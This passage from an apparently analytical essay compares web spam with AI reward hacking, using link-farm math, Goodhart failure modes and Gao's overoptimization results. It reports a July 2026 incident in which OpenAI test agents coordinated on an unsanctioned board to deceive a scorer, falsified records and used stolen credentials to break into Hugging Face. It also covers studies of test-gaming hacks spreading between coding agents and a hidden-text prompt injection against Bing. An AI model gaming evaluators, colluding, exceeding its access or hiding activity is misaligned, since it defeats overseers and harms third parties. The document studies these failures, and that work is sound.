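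It is much less clear how a developer would produce the first boy. The mother in the story chooses him, whereas a developer has to train an agent with some evaluator, and training can reinforce whatever fools that evaluator. Turner and Baker set this problem aside, because they warn against agents that are motivated by a grader, not against using a grader in training. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, from the research organisation FAR AI, addresses it more directly. FAR AI considered AI "helpers" that assess or oversee a main system, and judged that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly supplies its training signal. Exploits are also more likely if the main system has situational awareness, meaning it understands its own circumstances. They are less likely if the helper has little connection to the goal of training, as when it only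 inspects the system's internal workings. By that reasoning, an ordinary reward model is at risk of being exploited even if the agent never thinks about it.

A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, doubted that any realistic AI would resemble the first boy. The participant could not think of a reinforcement learning design that could scale to a very powerful AI and would not search for exploits. The participant made an exception for language models, because they had no planning module and needed protection only from adversarial inputs from the public. That exception is less reassuring now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks.

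### A system that its developers can alter

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose point to a further difference, which is that developers can read and change all of a neural network's weights, the numbers that make it up. They do this mainly through gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's performance and then adjusts the weights to improve it. Pope and Belrose contrast this with raising a child, where parents can only reward, punish and set an example. A search company has even less influence over a spammer, because it can lower his pages in the ranking but can't directly change his motives.

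Pope and Belrose also argue that developers can run many experiments on an AI and reset its memory each time, so that it can't adapt to them. Spammers, by contrast, learn from every change to a ranking system. In response to the treacherous turn, Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI is secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent will make it less likely to do so, because the circuitry behind the plot could be used to improve performance instead.

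This last argument is more convincing for plots that contribute nothing to the score than for exploits. Such plots take up capacity that training could put to better use. An exploit raises the score, so gradient descent will tend to preserve and strengthen it unless the evaluator recognises it as cheating. If a search company could edit spammers but chose its edits by their current rankings, it would make them better at spamming. Even a hidden aim might survive if it is why the agent works so hard to score well. Being able to alter an agent is an advantage, but developers still need to know which changes would be improvements.

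Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AI systems modelled on the human brain, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He pointed out that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, so not every learning process removes hidden aims. He also worried about the experiments, because if a future AI keeps learning as it works, as brains do, it may no longer be the system that its developers tested. Byrnes accepted that many of the essay's claims were plausible for AI trained like current language models, but he expected the most powerful systems to be different.

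Belrose replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that the argument applies to any AI that developers align with an optimization method that works directly on its internals, whether or not the AI resembles a language model. She asked why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to erase every secret desire, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so. She added that developers could experiment on an AI that keeps learning by letting it run in different environments and observing how it changes.

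Other critics focused on the difference between changing a network and understanding it. In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Mikhail Samin argued that access to the weights doesn't give developers control over what an AI thinks about. He also doubted that they could run the experiment they would most need, which is to convince a sufficiently intelligent AI that a simulation is the real world and that it can finally take over. Nate Soares similarly argued in *Quick takes on AI is easy to control* that developers can form theories about how an AI will behave once it sees real ways to subvert humanity, but they can't retrain it and try again if the theory turns out to be wrong. Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood the essay, which was about optimizing a network's internals and had almost nothing to do with interpreting them. This reply addresses the objection about understanding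 better than the one about testing.

Pope and Belrose also expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. A commenter in the same thread agreed that this would work if each generation could make the next share its aims in a fairly strong sense, but said it might not work if each could only prevent the next from causing a catastrophe. For example, every AI smarter than a human might behave well until it got a task that humans could hardly check, and then turn on them. The commenter still thought this weaker control could be very useful, because people could get a lot of work out of such systems in the meantime.

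### The crowd as the harder case

Manheim makes nearly the opposite claim from those who fear the single agent. He describes failures among several agents as more complex, more problematic and less well understood than those of one agent. His main illustration is the poker game Texas Hold'em. Without betting, a two-player game has about 2.8 trillion possible combinations of cards, and a third player multiplies that by roughly a thousand. Betting adds even more complexity, because each player has to work out what the others' bets reveal about their cards, knowing that some bets are meant to mislead. In one simplified version of the game, allowing two players to bet makes it about as complex as a four-player game with no betting.

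He divides the failures into five modes.

- **Accidental steering.** Several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not expect, and together they push it past the point where a metric works. Suppose that a metric tracks its goal up to a value of 10 and then reverses, and that five agents can each raise it by 3. None of them could do any harm alone, but together they take it to 15. In a real case, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
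- **Coordination failure.** Agents get in each other's way even though their goals are compatible. Researchers competing for a fixed pool of grants may all want science to advance, yet spend so much effort on applications that less research gets done.
- **Adversarial optimization.** One agent understands another's model of the world well enough to pick the situations in which that model does badly, as when a chess program chooses the openings its opponent plays worst. The Campbell's law model belongs here too.
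- **Input spoofing and filtering.** An agent feeds false evidence to another or hides true evidence from it. Fake product reviews are an example of spoofing. Traders who use private exchanges to keep their transactions out of sight are filtering.
- **Goal co-option.** An agent gains control of the system that another runs on or relies on, and changes its reward function, its outputs or the labels on its data.

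In Manheim's list, web spam fits best under adversarial optimization and spoofing. Much of what a single coding agent might do also fits there, if we treat the evaluator as the victim. An agent that rewrote its own tests would be closer to goal co-option. Manheim says his examples mostly involve two parties and the list leaves out manipulation by agents working together. Only accidental steering and coordination failure clearly depend on having several agents besides the evaluator. Most of the list therefore describes what one opponent can do, and it gives little reason to think that a crowd is worse.

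The boundaries between the modes are also uncertain. In an earlier post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim hoped that the five modes were exhaustive and did not overlap, but he wasn't sure of either. He used the Campbell's law model as an example of goal co-option in that post, then moved it to adversarial optimization in the paper.

His later description of the paper's key point is closer to Yudkowsky's view. He commented that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failure modes, caused by misaligned goals or a lack of coordination. In the example with five agents, the metric fails at 10 whether one agent or all five push it there. On this reading, many agents can reach a weak point in less predictable ways, but they don't create a new kind of weak point.

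Crowds may still be harder to deal with in practice. Manheim notes that limiting how hard a system optimizes can stop it from exploiting others, but does little to protect it from being exploited. Such limits are therefore more useful to a developer, who can restrain its own agent, than to a search company facing spammers.

Manheim's view also conflicts less with the fear of a treacherous turn than it first appears to, since many interacting agents could well be harder to predict even if a single agent could do more damage. He accepts that there are valid arguments for regarding a single dominant AI as the more important source of existential risk. He was arguing for studying interactions among the many fairly simple systems already in use, whose failures he thought had caused little disruption so far.

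### What each view predicts

Few of these writers discussed the four points of difference directly, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments. For comparison, the first row gives the view that spam and reward hacking are the same failure.

| View | Unity of purpose | Search strength | Information about the evaluator | Selection or planning | Evidence that would count against it |
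|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two are the same failure | Matters little for a given amount of search | Largely decides how badly the proxy fails | Matters if it makes the search more effective | Matters little, since both find the proxy's errors | A crowd and a single agent search equally hard against the same evaluator and do very different amounts of damage |
| One capable agent is harder | A lasting aim lets the agent save exploits and combine them | A few well-planned attempts can do more than many blind ones | The agent can learn when someone is checking | Planning | Capable agents cheat as often when watched as when unwatched, and never hold back an exploit they know |
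| A trained agent need not be an adversary | The agent may have no aim that conflicts with the evaluator's purpose | Training may search hard, but the agent need not look for exploits | Knowing how to fool the evaluator gives no reason to do it | Mostly selection, through habits that training rewards | Ordinary training produces agents that reliably prefer reward to a completed task, or that look for new exploits when old ones stop working |
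| Developers can alter the agent | Developers can change the agent's aims | Developers can redirect what the agent looks for | Developers can inspect the agent and repeat tests that it can't remember | Training removes plans that don't improve performance | Hidden aims survive determined efforts to train them away |
| A crowd is harder | Separate aims combine in ways that nobody intended | Different agents explore different parts of the system | Each agent has an incomplete picture of the others | Either, since accidental steering needs no plan | Failures caused by one agent prove as varied and hard to predict as those caused by many |

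## Whether unity of purpose makes gaming more effective

People who fear a single capable agent think its unity of purpose matters a great deal, but on Yudkowsky's view it matters only if it makes the search for exploits more effective. Web links are a case simple enough to calculate, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what more than a thousand AI agents did once they could work together.

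### What rivalry costs

Only one page can come first in the results for a query, so if two spammers sell the same pills, some of each one's effort only cancels out the other's. This wasted effort doesn't help the search engine much, because a spam page comes first whichever spammer wins.

Rivals also have little reason to take risks for each other. Each buys his own domains and hosting and puts in his own time. A spammer who tries a new trick may lose his site's place in the search results, and nobody will compensate him. If the trick works, others can copy it and take back what he gained, so he does best to keep it secret or sell it. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) describes spammers who connect their sites for mutual benefit, and others who do it under a financial agreement between a client and a service provider.

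Secrets of this kind don't seem to last long. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina defended publishing their analysis by saying that spammers already widely used all the techniques in it. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* (2005), a writer who followed the search trade said they had stopped reading the analysis after two pages because the methods were so familiar. Secrecy therefore probably limits a crowd of spammers less than the need for each one to benefit individually.

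### Two link farms

Google's PageRank algorithm gives every page a small base score and lets each page pass most of its score through its links. If the web has N pages and the damping factor is c, a page's score is (1 − c)/N plus c times the total it receives from the pages that link to it. Each of those pages divides its score equally among its links. The usual value of c is 0.85, and the average page scores 1/N.

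Suppose that a spammer has one target page, which he wants people to find, and 100 supporting pages. All the supporters link to the target, and the target links back to all of them. If t is the target's score and s is the score of each supporter, then

t = (1 − c)/N + 100cs

s = (1 − c)/N + ct/100

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

t = (1 + 100c) / (N(1 + c)) = 86 / (1.85N) ≈ 46.5/N

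Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other way of linking these pages gives the target a higher score.

Now suppose that a second spammer has an identical farm. Both remove the links from their targets to their supporters, and the two targets link only to each other. Each supporter now has just the basic score of (1 − c)/N, and each target passes its score to a partner that passes the same amount back:

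t = (1 − c)/N + 100c(1 − c)/N + ct

t = (1 + 100c)/N = 86/N

Each target has gained 85%. This agrees with Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's general formula, in which a target with k supporters, whose partner has m supporters, scores (ck + c²m)/((1 + c)N) + 1/N.

The two spammers gained without taking anything from the rest of the web. Their 202 pages have a total score of 202/N in both arrangements, but the combined score of the supporters in each farm fell from 54.5/N to 15/N, and the difference went to the targets. A lone spammer can't shift as much score to his target, because the target has to pass its score on to something and he has no second page worth promoting.

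The formula doesn't depend on who owns the pages. If one person owned both farms, he would get the same 86/N for each target, which fits Yudkowsky's view that the evaluator's errors are the same whoever exploits them. Ownership does affect whether the links get made. An alliance raises each target's score by c times what the partner would score alone, so the smaller farm gains more. If a farm with 100 supporters joined one with 1,000, its score would go from 46.5/N to about 437/N, while the larger farm's would go only from 460/N to about 500/N. If the two sold the same pills, the alliance would cut the larger farm's lead over its rival from tenfold to 14%.

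Larger alliances have similar problems. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered ten farms with 1,000 to 10,000 supporters each. If every target links to every other, all ten gain, but by their formulas the smallest farm's score rises from about 460/N to 4,150/N and the largest's only from 4,600/N to 5,200/N. If the targets link in a ring, the largest does worse than it would alone, so its owner has reason to leave or to charge the others for staying. Members also have reason to reject small farms. For example, two allied farms with 10 and 20 supporters should accept a third only if it has at least 16.

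They also examined all 1,606 ways of fully connecting the targets of four equal farms with 100 supporters each. A target's score ranged from about 32/N, which is less than it would score alone, to about 165/N. The table compares some of these arrangements, with scores as multiples of 1/N.

| Arrangement of the four farms | Favoured target | Each of the other three targets |
|---|---|---|
| Each farm alone | 46.5 | 46.5 |
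| Every target links to every other | 86 | 86 |
| Three targets link only to the fourth, which links back to them | 165 | 60 |
| All 403 other pages support one target | 186 | 0.5 |

Rivals could agree to the second arrangement without payment, and perhaps to the third, since even the three lesser targets do better than they would alone. No one would agree to the fourth without being paid for losing their page, but a single owner who cared about only one page would choose it. In this example, most of the benefit of unity comes from coordination that leaves every member better off. Completely sacrificing the other three adds only another 13% for the favoured target.

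This 2005 calculation covers one ranking signal, and search engines even then combined several. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also noted that the best structures are easier to detect, so spammers may accept a lower score to make their pattern of links less regular.

### Coordinating a crowd

A crowd can also get some of the benefits of unity by following a single instruction. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members all change their data in the same way to influence a model that a company trains on everyone's data. In one strategy, members add an unusual pattern to their data and pair it with a label the group has chosen. The group succeeds if the trained model then gives that label to any data containing the pattern.

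Suppose that a platform trains a model on 100,000 résumés, and 500 of the people who submitted them belong to such a group. The signal also occurs by chance in 0.1% of the other résumés, or about 100 of them, all with different labels from the group's. A model that learns the most common label for each pattern will find 500 examples on the group's side and 100 against, and the group will win. But if the members spread themselves evenly over fifty equally rare signals, each signal would have 10 résumés for it and about 100 against, and they would all fail. A group that makes up a share α of the data is sure to win in this simple model if

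α > (1 − α)ξ

where ξ is the share of everyone else's data that contains the signal. The rarer the signal, the smaller the group can be.

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory by training a language model more than two thousand times to predict people's skills from tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing platform. The results closely matched the theory, and very small groups had significant control over the model. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner later simulated fans who add an artist's song to carefully chosen positions in their playlists. Groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in that data.

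These groups asked very little of their members. Adding a pattern to a résumé takes almost no effort, and no member has to lose for the others to win. Spammers could organise something similar, as they did with link alliances. Getting rivals to follow a plan that will ruin some of them is much harder, and the OpenAI agents tried plans of that kind.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

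OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow the attack. The instructions made clear that any approach not using that weakness would fail. About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

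OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents on a service they all used. On the evening of July 8, one of them posted a request for help there, and others soon replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

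The agents learned how to work out the flag for any task within hours. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and concluded that a scorer would also check their records to see how they had obtained the flag, so they began several large projects to find a general way of deceiving it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check, and an agent could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flag. Because the agents cooperated, they spread this mistake along with their useful discoveries. When a new agent with plenty of budget left took over from the one that had started the board, its predecessor passed on both the method for finding the flag and the warning that this would not satisfy the scorer.

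This new agent became an important organiser. It sent about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods, and many of the recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work traceable to it. The agents also developed rules for claiming a task, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. Later they set up personal mailboxes and a way of signing messages to prove who had sent them.

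These arrangements did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work even though it had told everyone to wait. The signatures came after one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10, an agent found working credentials for the site, and on July 11 hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, though some perhaps only briefly. That rate may not hold for all of OpenAI's agents. The 1,200 on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started, and many had come to it because they were already looking for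 a way to cheat.

Most of the attackers seem to have wanted to know how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The AI systems labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as wanting to help other agents. They labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60, but the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

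The agents still had no general way to deceive the scorer when many of them stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12. The investigators suspect that an outside process stopped them, so nobody knows what they would have achieved with more time. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracted them.

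### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the agents' experiments were possible only because individual agents took risks that could not benefit them. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never finds out how the scorer treats that answer. Several agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended, even though a mistake in doing so could spoil their submissions. One agent did this with technical help from about half a dozen others and revealed part of the command that OpenAI used to run the scorer.

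Other experiments were more dangerous. One agent with little of its budget left agreed to try something that might crash its run permanently, and promised to report the result. Its record ends just after the experiment, with no report. The other agents then warned everyone not to repeat it. Organisers sometimes assigned an agent to recruit volunteers, and recruiters could be insistent. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others.

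Most of these sacrifices were probably small. Recruiters looked for agents that were running out of budget, and many volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway because their records showed they had already seen the flag. The clearest exception was an agent with a very large budget left. It also thought it had spoiled its chances, but it hesitated to end its run early for an experiment. It eventually agreed after the others urged it on, giving the reason "own utility maybe already near zero". The investigators found this case late and could not determine what happened next.

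Agents didn't always put the group first. The agent that first proposed gathering information after submission prepared to try a more ambitious version itself, then decided the risk to its own task was too high and removed what it had set up. Another considered keeping a method to itself for a while because it worried that a swarm of agents would use it and get the weakness fixed. A spammer with a new trick would have the same worry. Such caution seems to have been unusual, since agents mostly shared what they found even when they didn't clearly benefit.

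Refusals were even rarer, although many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part at all because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had gained access to, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

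The investigators had good access, but their account has important limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 agent records, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board from July 7 to 13. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records. The falsifications the investigators found were all small tests, but they could not rule out more skilful ones.

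There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse it. It made mistakes that sometimes took them a long time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The message counts are therefore better evidence than the accounts of why an agent gave up its run, because they depend less on judgement.

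The investigators also could not question the internal model, and studying how training had produced its behaviour was outside their scope. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training could explain much of the helpfulness without any deeper loyalty between copies.

### Spread without a common purpose

An exploit can also spread among agents that have no common project. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first produced agents that cheat by giving small open-weight models documents about how programming tests work, then training them by reinforcement learning with a test program known to be easy to fool. Two of these models served as sources. The researchers showed other agents code that a source had written for different tasks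 and that had passed the tests, then asked those agents to write their own. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test program and failed a stricter one.

The results varied widely between models. With ten examples from the more influential source, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted hacks 85% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77%, Claude Opus 5 17%, and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. Most of the open-weight models also stayed near zero, which may reflect a lack of skill as much as good behaviour. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could revise its code after seeing the error, it produced at least one hack in about 25% of cases with the same ten examples.

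Hu and colleagues next removed the source. They built chains in which each agent saw only passing code from the agent before it. Let x be the share of hacks in the passing code at one step, k the number of examples each agent sees, θ the chance that an agent copies a hack when exactly one of its examples contains one, and u the chance that it passes when none of them do. If x is small, the chance of seeing one hacked example is about kx, so each attempt produces a hack with a probability of about kθx. Dividing by u gives the new share among passing code:

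x (next step) ≈ (kθ/u) × x

The hacks spread if kθ/u is greater than 1 and die out if it is less. For example, suppose agents see five examples (k = 5), copy a single hack 10% of the time (θ = 0.1), and solve 40% of tasks without hacked examples (u = 0.4). Then kθ/u is 1.25, and a 2% share of hacks grows to 2.5% at the next step. If the agents solve 80% of tasks instead, kθ/u is 0.625, and the share falls to 1.25% because there are more good solutions.

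The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Genuine solutions diluted the hacks on the full set of tasks, but hacks persisted in several chains on tasks that a model could solve no more than half the time. In one set of chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacks became more common after the source was gone, and the code comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive.

The formula doesn't require the agents to want the same thing, or even to know about each other. Each one only has to find the previous agent's code worth copying. Spammers copy successful tricks similarly, and in both cases the evaluator helps the trick spread by marking it as a success. Hu and colleagues set up their source agents to cheat, so the experiment measures how easily cheating spreads once it exists, not how often it would arise.

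The cheating also spread from planner to coder. When a source wrote only a plan and a clean agent wrote the code, Llama 3.3 70B produced at least one hack on 16% of problems with a single attempt, and on 41% when the planner could respond to its results. With a clean planner it produced none. In a different test, an agent had to assign each task to one of four coders. Several models chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of it, which gave the cheating more influence without the models having to adopt it themselves.

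Honest members could still protect the group. Hu and colleagues had one source agent and three clean agents attempt the same task, and another agent combined their work into a final answer. When at least one clean agent had also passed the tests, the final answer almost never contained a hack. When only the source had passed, its hack often survived with some models. ExploitGym's impossible tasks were an extreme version of the second situation, because an honest agent had no genuine solution to offer.

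### Copies of one model

The 1,200 agents on the message board were a crowd in several respects. They had separate tasks, budgets and memories, and one agent's discoveries were of no use to the others until it posted them. They misunderstood each other, disagreed about plans and had to check who was speaking. If we count agents by what they know, there were clearly many.

The agents look much more like a single agent in their willingness to help each other. The investigators saw little sign of agents trying to benefit from the board without contributing, and some agents risked their own runs for results they would never see. Agents also seemed to understand very terse messages from strangers. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Spammers need contracts or payments to get this kind of cooperation, if they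 can get it at all.

The agents may not have cooperated mainly because they were copies, though. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol cooperated with copies of the internal model, so cooperation did not require shared weights. Training in collaboration could have had the same effect on quite different models. The agents also had better reasons to cooperate than two spammers who sell the same pills. One agent's pass did not lower another's score, and a general method of deceiving the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Much of what looked like loyalty could have been an ordinary alliance, like that of two link farms that both go from 46.5 to 86. The agents that gave up a run with budget left are harder to explain this way, but there were few clear cases, and those agents may have thought they had already failed.

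Copies of one model share weaknesses more closely than people in a crowd do. A search engine faces some site owners who cheat and many who don't, and an exploit that tempts one may not interest another. A system made up entirely of copies lacks this mixture. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the same ten examples led to hacks in 85% of one model's submissions and less than 1% of another's. If a developer ran a thousand copies of the first model, most would probably adopt the exploit once they had seen it, even if they had no common aim and never communicated about it.

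## How hard each side searches for exploits

The agents on OpenAI's message board could quickly share half-finished discoveries, which rival spammers have little reason to do. This matters because many exploits take several steps. If Yudkowsky is right that a wide enough search will find a proxy's errors, we need to know how widely each side can search, which depends on more than the number of attempts.

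### Attempts, variety and partial success

Suppose an exploit has three steps, and an attempt has a 1% chance of getting any one step right. Someone who must get all three right at once needs a million attempts on average. Someone who can recognise a step that works and keep it needs about 100 attempts per step, or 300 in total.

A crowd usually falls between these two. Suppose 1,000 spammers each make one attempt a day. If none of them can recognise a partial success, the group will need about 1,000 days. If each remembers the steps he has found but tells nobody, the average spammer will need 300 days, but the luckiest will typically finish in about 18. If they all share what they find every evening, they will almost certainly finish in three days, because the chance that all 1,000 miss the next step on a given day is about 1 in 23,000.

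In this example, recognising partial success saves far more effort than sharing it. Spammers who keep their progress secret make about 18,000 attempts in total, those who share it make about 3,000, and those who can't tell when they are getting closer make a million. Real spammers copy each other after a delay, so they probably share more than the first group but less than the second. They are often worse than either group at recognising progress, because a page can rise in the rankings for many reasons. By contrast, when a coding agent runs the visible tests, the results show immediately which ones pass.

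The crowd's main advantage is variety. Suppose an exploit depends on an obscure piece of knowledge that any one person has a 1% chance of having. Among 1,000 unrelated people, somebody will almost certainly have it. But if a particular model has a 1% chance of having it, running 1,000 copies leaves the chance at 1%, because either all the copies have it or none do. The copies can still try different things, but they are likely to overlook the same things.

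Keeping the best version helps only if the searcher can tell which version works. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE's branching search with two simpler methods, Linear and Autoresearch. Both revise a single line of versions, but Autoresearch returns the one with the highest score. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap between visible and hidden tests with Autoresearch. The open-source agent OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. The choice of method made little difference to Claude Code's gap, which was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three. The visible score rises when an agent gets closer to either a working program or an exploit, so a search method that keeps the highest-scoring version may be keeping either.

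### What spam has to earn

A spammer pays for his own attempts, so he will search only for exploits he expects to be profitable. Suppose the exploit in the example would earn $5,000 before the search engine blocked it, and each attempt costs $10 in writing, hosting and lost sites. A spammer who can keep each step expects to spend $3,000 and profit by $2,000. If a rival copies the trick and takes half the earnings, the spammer loses $500. A spammer who can't recognise the steps would have to spend $10 million, so he won't start.

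A search engine can leave many weaknesses unexploited for years, as long as finding them would cost spammers more than they would earn. It can also discourage spammers without fixing a weakness, by more quickly catching those who exploit it.

Language models have lowered these costs. Judith Donath and Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*, a 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, that the models make it trivially easy to produce huge quantities of text, and that people had already noticed a large increase in worthless pages. They gave no figures for the savings. If an attempt in the example cost 10 cents instead of $10, finding the exploit step by step would cost $30, and exploits worth only $50 would become profitable. Trying all three steps at once would still cost $100,000. Cheaper text therefore helps spammers most with exploits they can find step by step.

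Cheap text makes spam more profitable only up to a point, because more spammers then compete for the same top places. It may also make spam less varied if they all use the same few models. But a spammer can now have an AI agent search for exploits by testing variations and keeping what works. That search would be much more like a single agent's, though the motives behind it would still be the spammer's.

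Donath and Schneier also expected an industry to develop around manipulating chatbots' answers. Their example was Mark Riedl, a computer science professor who added a line to his website, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing's chatbot soon described him that way. One person did this with almost no work, which suggests that a new evaluator may at first have weaknesses that are easy to find.

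### What an agent can spend

The developer pays for an AI agent's attempts and normally sets a budget in advance for the whole task. An agent that has used a tenth of its budget and still fails the tests doesn't get to keep the rest, so it loses nothing by trying again. It may therefore look for exploits that no spammer would bother with, such as a way to pass a single test that nobody will run again.

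Training is an even larger search, and partial successes carry over from one attempt to the next. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI developer Poolside describes how quickly its model Laguna M.1 found an exploit during reinforcement learning. Over a weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have placed it above much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no such jump. Poolside's staff suspected an exploit, found it easily and fixed it.

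More search after training doesn't reliably stop agents from gaming tests. Zhao and colleagues found that the typical gap between visible and hidden test results never closed during their runs, and that the gap in the worst tenth of cases often grew. Further work gave agents time to improve their programs, but also to find new ways of passing the visible tests without improving them.

### Gao's experiment

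*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known measurement of how search strength affects a proxy. It examines what happens to the true goal as a language model is pushed harder towards a high proxy score. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judgement with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons to serve as proxies.

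They then optimized against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it likes best. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods, they measured how far the model's answers had moved from where they began using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after optimization. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n:

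KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this number, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

R (best-of-n) = d(α − βd)

R (reinforcement learning) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much the optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls.

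Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the highest-scoring of about 147 answers. It falls to about 0.95 with 1,000 answers and about 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it held. This makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

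Proxy reward models could withstand more optimization when they were larger, which gave them a smaller β, or were trained on more data. When Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger, more capable model exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one. It gave better answers to begin with and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

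The experiment also showed how hard it is to compare search strength across methods. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a given result, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by proxy score instead. KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, and a small change directed at raising a score can affect it more than a large undirected one.

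Gao and colleagues warned against extending their results to more capable systems. They didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart effects, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy, because their models were not powerful enough. They thought the formulas might no longer hold once models could do this. The warning applies with some force to today's coding agents, which can read documentation, run programs and look for the test files. The experiment describes well what happens when a system without a plan selects harder and harder on an imperfect score, so it is a better model of AIDE choosing between programs than of Codex writing one.

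### When the largest errors outgrow quality

If a proxy were the true goal plus ordinary random noise, as in the simplest version of u = v + d, the gold reward should have kept rising with the proxy, but it fell. Gao and colleagues thought the main cause was that their optimized answers had moved outside the range of the proxies' training data. Several mathematical papers point to the probability of very large errors as a further cause of such failures.

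A distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution, and a heavy tail if they remain fairly common. Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A proxy adds an error that is never below 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. This error has a variance of 0.75, so it varies less than quality does. The table compares it with a normally distributed error with the same variance.

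| Share of answers kept, by highest proxy score | Average quality with normal error | Average quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.0001% | 3.7 | 0.03 |

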